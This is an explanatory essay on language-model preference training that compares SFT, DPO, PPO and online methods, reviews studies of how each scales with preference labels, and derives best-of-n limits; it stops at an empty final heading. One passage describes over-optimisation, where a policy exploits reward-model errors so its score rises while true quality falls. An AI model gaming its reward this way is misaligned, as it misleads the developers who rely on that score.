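# Why offline preference training levels off while online reinforcement learning keeps gaining

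## How a language model is trained on preferences, and what offline and online mean

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers collect judgements, from people or from another AI system, about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and then adjust the model to make the better kind of response more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

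Developers can run this stage offline or online. An offline method uses responses collected before training began. In an online method, the model writes new responses as it trains, and those responses are scored. Several research groups have found that offline methods gain little from extra data after a point, while online methods gain more, though not in every experiment. This is odd because, in theory, the leading offline method and the standard online one are designed to produce the same result.

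### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the rejected one.

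The label records only that the rater preferred the GPT-4 answer, not how much better it was or whether the rater liked it for being right, cautious or simply longer. Both responses also came from models other than the one a developer might now want to train on the pair.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use a preference pair. The developer gives the model the prompt and the GPT-4 answer, then adjusts its weights so that each token of that answer becomes more probable. Researchers call the model under training the policy and write π(y|x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x, so the SFT loss is −log π(y₊|x), where y₊ is the GPT-4 answer. The loss does not use the "Jacob Zuma" answer. Developers also run SFT on example answers written by people, usually before any preference training. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the reference policy,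 π_ref, and later training penalizes the policy for moving away from it.

### A reward model, then PPO

RLHF in its classic form uses both halves of the pair, and it does so in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score r(x, y). In practice this is a language model whose final output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

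P(y₊ beats y₋) = exp r(x, y₊) / [exp r(x, y₊) + exp r(x, y₋)] = σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks either response, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities as they were, and so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal relative scores but never absolute ones. The formula also assumes one underlying scale of quality. That is doubtful when a dataset pools the labels of many raters who disagree, an objection that Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, accept before using the formula anyway, as nearly everyone does.

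Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the labels in the dataset come out as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

For the PRISM pair, each step widens the gap between the scores of the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer. The finished network can then score responses that no rater has seen, such as a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa", but those scores may be inaccurate.

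In the second stage the developer trains the policy to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. The KL-regularised objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those same responses. The number β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy would be free to exploit errors in the reward model, and its score could go on rising while the true quality of its responses fell, which is over-optimisation.

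This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's score, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π_opt is the best policy. With β at 0.1, if one response scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference policy.

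Nobody can compute Z(x), however, because it is a sum over every possible response. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). That allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of just 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses.

The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In the language-model version, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the outcome was than a separate value network predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers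 the others, making several passes over the batch before sampling a new one. Repeated passes are risky because the policy drifts away from the version that wrote the samples, so PPO limits the credit for making a token more likely. With the common setting of 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, there is no further credit for raising that probability above 0.12. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The average without the limit was negative because of a collapse on one task.

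REINFORCE is an older, simpler related method. It multiplies the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability by the response's score, usually after subtracting a baseline from the score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value network.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

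Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starts from the exact solution above and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Any score can therefore be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from the Z(x) term. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

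P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( β log[ π_opt(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x) ] − β log[ π_opt(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) ] ).

What remains is a prediction about labels that contains no reward model and no uncomputable sum. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy under training in place of π_opt and fit it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x) ] − β log[ π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) ] ).

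The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. It scores a response by how much more or less probable the response is under the policy than under the reference policy.

For the PRISM pair, with β at 0.1, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If the log-ratio later reaches +2 for the preferred answer (the policy assigns it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy does) and −3 for the rejected answer (about a twentieth of the probability), the difference is 5. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.474.

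A gradient step on the pair raises log π(y₊|x) and lowers log π(y₋|x), with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5. When the log-ratios differ by 50, the margin is 5 and the weight is about 0.007, roughly a seventy-fifth of its starting value, so the pair contributes almost nothing to further training, however often it is reused. A difference of 50 can come from modest changes per token, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. For example, two 100-token answers reach it if the log-probability of each token rises by 0.25 in one answer and falls by 0.25 in the other.

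Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, values of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3. The loss can therefore improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert illustrates this risk in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF with a training run of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Developers still use DPO, and Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models trained with it or with a mixture that includes it. DPO needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model, and the core of the loss takes a few lines of code. It still needs the frozen reference policy, but a developer can compute that policy's log-probabilities once and store them.

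Online DPO keeps this loss but applies it to pairs of responses that the current policy has just written.

### What offline and online mean

SFT on the PRISM pair and ordinary DPO are both offline because the policy generates no text during training and only reassigns probability to two existing texts. PPO is online. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the training responses from whether the dataset is fixed. Training is on-policy if the current policy generated the responses and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. It is offline if the dataset stays fixed during training. Offline and off-policy training usually go together. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that even when a developer draws the pairs from the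 starting policy, the policy changes after a few updates and the stored responses no longer come from it.

The boundary between on-policy and off-policy sampling is not sharp. To save time, the system in *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* generates new responses while the policy is still learning from earlier ones, so each response comes from a slightly outdated copy. Strictly speaking, this is off-policy, but the copy is far closer to the policy than GPT-4 is to another developer's model, so it makes sense to treat responses from very recent copies as on-policy.

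The online methods differ more among themselves. In online training with a fixed reward model, the developer trains the reward model once, on the original pairs, and then uses it to score everything the policy writes. No person or annotating model reviews the new responses. Guo and colleagues stress that this is a weakness, because the reward model was trained on old responses and must score new ones that may be unlike any in its training data.

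Online training with fresh labels collects judgements on some of the policy's new responses as training proceeds. How often it does so varies widely. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and retraining the reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from the earlier SFT models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams behind Anthropic's early assistants and Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle weekly. In Guo and colleagues' online DPO, a large model, PaLM 2-L, labelled two new responses from the smaller policy at every training step. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gemini-based model to simulate the human raters, and compares a version that restarts training after every 25,600 new labels with one that updates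 the reward model and the policy after every 64.

The literature uses "offline" and "online" inconsistently, and "offline RLHF" varies the most. Asghari and colleagues use it for a procedure that collects labels on the starting policy's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy on freshly sampled responses with a variant of REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues write "offline PPO" because the algorithm collects no further labels from people. Guo and colleagues classify the same reinforcement-learning step as online because the policy generates the responses. *SAIL*, a paper on online alignment, uses "offline RLHF" for methods that rely on fixed preference datasets, a description that fits DPO.

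| Kind of training | Who writes the responses | Where the signal comes from | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline (SFT, DPO) | Anyone, before training starts | Existing labels | "offline DAP" in Guo and colleagues |
| Online with a fixed reward model | The current policy | A reward model that no longer changes | "offline RLHF" in Asghari and colleagues; "offline PPO" in Xiong and colleagues; "online" in Swamy and colleagues |
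| Online with fresh labels | The current policy | New labels, with or without a reward model | "online RLHF" in Asghari and colleagues; "online AI feedback" in Guo and colleagues |

A flat curve labeled "offline RLHF" may therefore provide no evidence about DPO. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, that label refers to reinforcement learning with a reward model that has stopped learning.

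### Three things that "more data" can mean

"More data" is also ambiguous. It can mean more labelled pairs, each of which requires a judgement and adds new information about what raters prefer. It can mean more prompts. DPO cannot use a new prompt without responses, but PPO can use it immediately because the policy writes the responses and the reward model scores them. It can also mean more samples, where the policy writes further responses to prompts it already has and the reward model scores those too, which requires only computing time.

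The numbers of prompts, human labels and preference pairs can differ widely. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts had no human labels. Labellers ranked several outputs for each reward-model prompt, so there were more pairs than prompts. A ranking of four outputs, for example, yields six pairs.

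In other experiments, the numbers of prompts, responses and labels rise together. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues samples 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and obtains one label per prompt. It then samples 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and scores them with the reward model alone, which makes 2,048 responses for every 64 labels. Their charts show the number of labels on the horizontal axis, but as labels increase, so do prompts and unlabelled responses. Anyone who claims that a method levels off with more data therefore needs to specify which of these grew.

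### Same labels, same optimum

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs can use either DPO or PPO with a fixed reward model. The two methods can start from the same SFT model and use the same labels. Both rely on the Bradley-Terry formula and aim for the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence. Swamy and colleagues proved that they give the same policy under ideal conditions. These conditions are that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, training finds the exact optimum of each loss, and the network can represent the optimal policy. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage of the possible responses, but it doesn't establish how close the shared policy comes to the truly best one, even with unlimited data.

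There is a more general reason to expect no advantage from training a reward model first. The reward model cannot contain more information about the raters than the labels it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none, since no rater sees the samples. Yet Swamy and colleagues found that two-stage online methods generally outperformed purely offline ones in comparisons from universities, companies and open-source projects. Since the equivalence is a theorem, any such gap has to arise because real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, or because the runs compared differed in data and tuning.

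## What happens to each method as preference labels are added

If DPO and PPO produce the same policy from the same labels, their results should improve together as labels are added. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training one model with SFT, DPO and PPO on identical preference pairs at several dataset sizes. The largest experiment on label count, by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026), compared four forms of reinforcement learning with a reward model. The evidence on SFT and offline DPO comes from smaller studies that used different models, tests and kinds of data.

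### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

All four algorithms started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT. The team collected one preference label for each of 200,000 training prompts from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. The rater's scores for the two responses determined the Bradley-Terry probability that each would win, and the winner was drawn at random using those probabilities. The win rate is the simulated rater's average probability, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, that the trained model's response would beat the starting model's, so a model that has learned nothing scores 0.5.

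Offline RLHF collects every label on the starting model's responses. Periodic RLHF restarts every 25,600 labels, or about eight times over 200,000 labels. At each restart, it retrains both networks on all the data collected so far and uses the new policy to generate the next pairs of responses. Online RLHF updates every 64 labels and never restarts. Information-directed exploration does the same but also chooses which two responses to send for labelling.

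All four methods, including "offline RLHF", train the policy on its own fresh samples with a reward model, so they differ mainly in whether the labelled responses come from the starting model or from later policies. Comparing offline with periodic RLHF isolates this difference best, because the two share a training procedure. Online RLHF differs in other ways too. It favours the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses to each prompt when training the policy, and for every 64 labels it trains the policy on 512 ordered pairs, compared with 128 in offline RLHF.

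Offline RLHF's win rate kept improving as labels were added, but the other three algorithms did much better. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF at 200,000. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, notes that periodic and plain online RLHF helped but did not close that gap. Collecting fresh labels therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, and choosing which pairs to label accounts for much of the rest.

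To choose pairs, the algorithm attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, together adding well under 5% to its size. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ most where the existing labels provide the least guidance. The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the networks. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would add almost no information, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

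Online training was also unstable at first. The policy update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats its partner. If p is 0.8, the better response gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. With this rule, the online runs improved for a while and then collapsed. The team could avoid the collapse by keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, but both reduced performance. They solved the problem by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.01, for illustration, the two signals become +0.31 and −0.29, so each pair gives a slight net push towards the text that the policy wrote. The support for the nudge is empirical. In other studies, an online method without such a fix could look worse than an offline one simply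 because it was trained for too long.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF that used a reward model. Earlier work on online DPO had more encouraging results, and a better-tuned version might do better. Still, fresh labels alone were not enough to produce the large gain in this setup.

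### The thousandfold projection

The study's most striking number is a projected 1,000-fold gain: one million labels with information-directed exploration would match one billion with offline RLHF. It comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rates,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. At n = a the win rate is 0.5. Beyond that, every doubling of the labels multiplies the remaining shortfall, 1 − w, by 2^(−b). If b were 0.1, for example, each doubling would remove about 7% of the shortfall.

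Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n labels under exploration:

n_off = a_off · (n/a_exp)^(b_exp/b_off).

When b_exp is larger than b_off, the gain n_off/n keeps growing with n. In the published figures, exploration with about 20,000 labels matches offline RLHF with 200,000, and exploration with one million is projected to match offline RLHF with one billion. Between those two points, the exploration labels increase 50-fold and the offline labels 5,000-fold, so b_exp must be about 2.2 times b_off. The projection is sensitive to that ratio. If the match at 20,000 labels stays fixed, a ratio of 2.0 would give a gain of 500 at one million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500.

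Nobody has measured either end of the projected comparison. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a million labels is five times what it could supply and a billion is 5,000 times. The fit also can't show whether either method levels off below a win rate of 1, because its formula climbs towards 1 for any positive b. If offline RLHF levelled off below a win rate that exploration reached, no number of offline labels would match it, and the gain would be infinite. If exploration levelled off first, the gain could stop far short of 1,000.

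The tenfold gain was measured in a single simulation. The simulator generates its choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models being tested also assume. Real raters who disagree with one another or change their standards might produce curves of a different shape. Using a much larger model as the simulated rater makes the task harder to learn, but the labels still follow the formula that the reward models assume.

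Older, smaller experiments also suggest that fresh labels help. *D2PO* (2024) compared methods at the same total number of preferences. Standard DPO and online training with a static reward model both did much worse than methods that collected new preferences during training, even when given much more data. The static reward model result is more informative because that method samples from the current policy, and sampling did not make up for old labels. D2PO itself uses fresh labels to update a response-scoring model, then uses that model to label more responses. On the Word Collector task, it reached a reward of about 35 with 100 preferences, while online training on true labels alone needed 300. The advantage was less clear on a mathematics task. Xiong and colleagues found that one round of DPO with online data gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than offline DPO with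 a larger stock of offline data.

### What DPO gains from more pairs

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, after SFT, on 10,000 or 100,000 offline pairs. They then trained the 10,000-pair model on up to 10,000 more pairs of its own responses. The chat score below comes from a modified version of Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenLLM is an average over tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

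| Training | Arena-Hard, modified | OpenLLM |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| Offline DPO, 100,000 pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| Offline DPO on 10,000 pairs, then online DPO on 1,000 | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| Offline DPO on 10,000 pairs, then online DPO on 5,000 | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| Offline DPO on 10,000 pairs, then online DPO on 10,000 | 14.6 | 55.32 |

The first 10,000 offline pairs added 3.9 points to the chat score, and the next 90,000 added 2.2. Following the first 10,000 with 10,000 online pairs instead gave nearly the same score, using 20,000 pairs in total rather than 100,000. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, the 100,000 offline pairs helped a little, but the online pairs had no effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to acquire new knowledge from its own responses.

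The differences in chat score are small for a test of this size. With 500 questions, a win rate near 14% has a sampling error of about a point and a half, although the error on a difference is smaller when the models answer the same questions. The online and offline runs also differed in their labels and prompts, as well as in the source of their responses. The online labels came from PairRM, an existing ranking model that picked the best and worst of five responses, so they reflected what PairRM had learned from its own training data. The online prompts all came from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, whereas 28% of the offline pool was comparisons from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Some of the online advantage may come from prompts closer to the test. The online sampling was also not continuous, because the checkpoint wrote all its responses before the online stage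 began.

Yu and colleagues were more optimistic about offline data than the table alone might suggest. They trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs for varying numbers of steps. On each dataset, performance soon stopped improving or began to fall, but larger datasets reached higher performance before this happened. New pairs may therefore still help DPO after more training steps have stopped helping. A random 100,000 pairs also beat every set of 10,000 chosen by response length, quality, diversity or the gap between the two ratings.

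Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) later reached almost the opposite result about selection in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to predict the probability that each response would beat each of the others. They call the variance of these probabilities the preference variance. "Are you an AI assistant?" produces much the same answer each time, so every probability is near one half and the variance is close to zero. "How to hack a computer?" may produce both refusals and instructions, so the probabilities spread out. They proved that, for pairs drawn from the current policy, the size of the DPO gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves this limit.

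They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all of UltraFeedback and tested checkpoints along the way. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, rose from 24.2% before training to a peak of 36.5% after 64.4% of the data, and ended at 36.4%. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 21.3% to a peak of 29.1% and ended at 28.8%. A second model, trained only on the tenth of the prompts with the highest preference variance, ended at 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 30.3% on Arena-Hard.

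Guo, Li and colleagues put the standard error of these scores at one to two points. The drop after the peak is much smaller than that, so the curve shows a plateau, not a decline. The gap between the selected tenth and the full dataset on AlpacaEval is also within the error. Most of the data added nothing measurable, but the peak comes from a checkpoint within one run whose learning rate shrank on a schedule, so later pairs had less influence than earlier ones. Separate runs on different amounts of data would give a cleaner curve. The selection also relied on a reward model that needed its own training labels. The source of the UltraFeedback annotations is in some doubt too, since the study describes them as human while Yu and colleagues list GPT-4 as the judge.

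The two selection results may both be right. Yu and colleagues trained a small model that still had much to learn from ordinary pairs, while Guo, Li and colleagues trained a larger one that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) also reports an uneven DPO curve. Averaged over three runs, improvement generally rose with the share of the data used, but it dipped at around 60% and flattened towards 100%. The runs varied considerably depending on which subset of the data was used.

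The clearest counterexample to an early DPO plateau comes from a different kind of task, vision-text compression, which turns a long document into page images so that a model can read it in fewer tokens. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this task in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*. On their benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 55.6 when it read plain text but only 35.1 when it read images. To close the gap, they built preference pairs from the model's own answers, with its answer from text as preferred and its answer from images as rejected. DPO scored 43.3 with 10,000 training examples, 50.3 with 30,000 and 53.8 with 100,000. SFT on the text-based answers started higher, at 45.4, but reached only 48.4.

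DPO was still gaining at 100,000 examples, though more slowly. It improved by about 15 points per tenfold increase in data over the first interval and about 7 over the second. Part of the slowdown may be because the model was already close to its own text-reading score. These pairs are unusually clean, because the preferred answer nearly always comes from a better view of the same document, and no rater's opinion is involved. The result shows that offline DPO can keep improving up to 100,000 examples when the pairs carry a consistent signal, but not that it would do so with 100,000 human judgements of chat responses.

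The same experiment included an online method, on-policy distillation. The model writes an answer from the images, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the ones it would have assigned if given the text. This method scored 49.9 with 10,000 examples and 54.0 with 30,000, slightly above DPO's score with 100,000. The team did not run it at 100,000 because of the cost of sampling. Online training again needed fewer examples, but it also received a correction at every token, which provides far more information than one preference label per pair.

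*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes closest to comparing several methods in one setup, though it did not include PPO. As the number of examples increased from 500 to 7,500, scores on the MATH benchmark rose from 61% to 72% for SFT and from 74% to 78% for DPO, but fell for GRPO.

### Dividing a budget between SFT and preference pairs

Two further studies examine how best to split a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. Their SFT examples are demonstrations, each a prompt with one good response, rather than the preferred responses from preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The experiments covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

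Below 1,000 examples, using all the data for SFT worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT, so the mixture could matter as much as a fourfold difference in quantity. The vision-text result was similar, with SFT ahead at 10,000 examples and DPO ahead later, but the lead changed at a very different number of examples.

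When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, without SFT, smaller models improved little or not at all, and even larger ones improved only modestly in mathematics. The base models often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, and the DPO penalty for leaving the reference policy discouraged a switch to step-by-step solutions. When the researchers first spent less than 10% of the budget on SFT, results on analytical tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 15 to 20%. A flat DPO curve can thus come from a poor starting policy, and adding preference pairs would be an expensive way to fix that.

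Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extended the question to models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that the exact split matters less than this might suggest. The range of splits that reach at least 90% of the best observed performance is typically 55% to 75% as wide as the full range from no SFT to only SFT. Below 5,000 examples, the results were noisy and performance sometimes fell as data were added, so the team based its analysis on budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples.

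The pattern held when GRPO replaced DPO, with somewhat larger fluctuations. The study is not a direct comparison of offline and online training, because a GRPO example is not equivalent to a labelled preference pair. In these experiments, it is a prompt whose responses a reward model or an automatic check can score. Wang and colleagues did not test PPO, and their largest budget is less than a tenth of the 200,000 labels in the DeepMind experiment.

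### Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model also slows down

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence against the simple view that offline training levels off while online training keeps improving. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, they used PPO and GRPO to train more than 20 models, mostly from the 9-billion-parameter GLM4. They trained their reward models on preference pairs for chat and on correct-or-incorrect labels for mathematics and code, then kept them fixed.

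When PPO trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's score rose steadily, but results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. The number of preference labels stayed the same while prompts and sampled responses increased. Sampling more responses per prompt had a similar effect. Going from one response to four gave most of the benefit, going to 16 added less, and the score on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, dropped at 16.

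A larger reward model helped modestly. Averaged over five benchmarks, the SFT model scored 50.7. PPO with four responses per prompt raised this to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 16 responses the scores were 53.0 and 53.6, so the larger model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. GRPO gave similar results. The larger reward model helped mainly on reasoning, and the smaller one did better on AlignBench. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

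Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. A stronger policy starts from a higher score and has less room to improve, and it may also write responses whose flaws a smaller reward model cannot detect. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

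These results are compatible with those of Asghari and colleagues, whose offline RLHF also improved more slowly than the versions with fresh labels. They rule out the idea that on-policy sampling alone guarantees continued gains. They are weaker evidence about labels, because Hou and colleagues varied the number of labels only when training reward models. For those experiments, they used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 answers from a fixed model. Accuracy improved with more data, and for the same number of training examples, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. With 40 solutions per question, the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. Hou and colleagues did not train a policy against each of these reward models, so their experiments do not show how far the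 extra labels would have raised PPO's plateau.

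## What each method would reach with unlimited data

A training curve can flatten because the method has reached the best policy its loss allows, or because it is still improving, but very slowly. Extra pairs help only in the second case. We can help tell the cases apart by working out what policy each method would reach with unlimited labels, a network that could represent any distribution, and training that always found the lowest loss. Under those conditions, SFT on preferred responses would still stop at a low limit. DPO has the same limit as reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the developer sets that limit through β.

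### SFT stops at the distribution of winners

Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair from one fixed source, μ, asks a rater to pick the better one, and trains the policy on the winners. Let w(y) be the probability that a winner is response y, leaving the prompt out of the notation. The average SFT loss is then

−Σ w(y) log π(y) = H(w) + KL(w ‖ π).

H(w), the entropy of the winners, does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals w, so the loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of winners exactly. More pairs give a more accurate estimate of w but do not change it. The optimal policy also does not depend on where the model started, so if the source writes worse responses than the model already does, SFT on its winners can make the model worse.

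To see how good the winners are, imagine a perfect judge. Rank the source's responses from worst to best and give each a quantile u, the share of the source's responses that it beats. Random responses have an average quantile of 1/2. A winner's quantile is below u only if both responses fall below u, which has probability u², so the winners have density 2u. It follows that

average quantile = ∫ u · 2u du = 2/3,

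KL(w ‖ μ) = ∫ 2u log(2u) du = log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 nats,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. This is best-of-two sampling. Its output beats a fresh response from the source two times in three.

For the best of n samples, the win rate is n/(n+1) and the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that both formulas are upper bounds and are nearly exact when every individual response is improbable. Prompts with few plausible answers leave less room for improvement. With two equally likely answers, best-of-two sampling returns the better one three times in four, which gives a win rate of 0.625 and a KL divergence of 0.13.

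SFT on winners improves a policy efficiently. It reaches an average quantile of 2/3 at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and the minimum for any policy is about 0.17. But the improvement stops early, because a response can win only if the source wrote it at least once in the pair. However good the judge, w(y) is therefore never more than 2μ(y). If the source writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, that answer makes up at most two in a million winners.

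### Repeating the step raises the ceiling

The developer can now draw new pairs from the trained policy, have them judged, and train on the new winners. The better of two best-of-two responses is the best of four original responses. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, uses this fact to reach large n through repeated small steps. The last column below assumes that the source's scores follow a bell curve.

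| Rounds | Equivalent to | Average quantile | KL from the source, in nats | Average score, in standard deviations above the source's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 2 | 2/3 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Best of 4 | 4/5 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 3 | Best of 8 | 8/9 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 4 | Best of 16 | 16/17 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Each round of online training needs raters or a reward model to judge new responses. Online training therefore raises the limit on what SFT can reach, which no number of additional pairs from the original source can do. A developer could also raise this limit offline by collecting 16 responses to each prompt and training on the best, but that requires a different kind of dataset rather than more pairs.

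Real judges make mistakes, which slows the process but doesn't stop it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies generative models retrained on outputs that users picked, such as the one image in four that a Midjourney user chooses to enlarge. It proves that if the picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, or its extension to more than two options, repeated rounds of retraining converge on the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce, and all variation in score disappears.

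### Three responses, worked through

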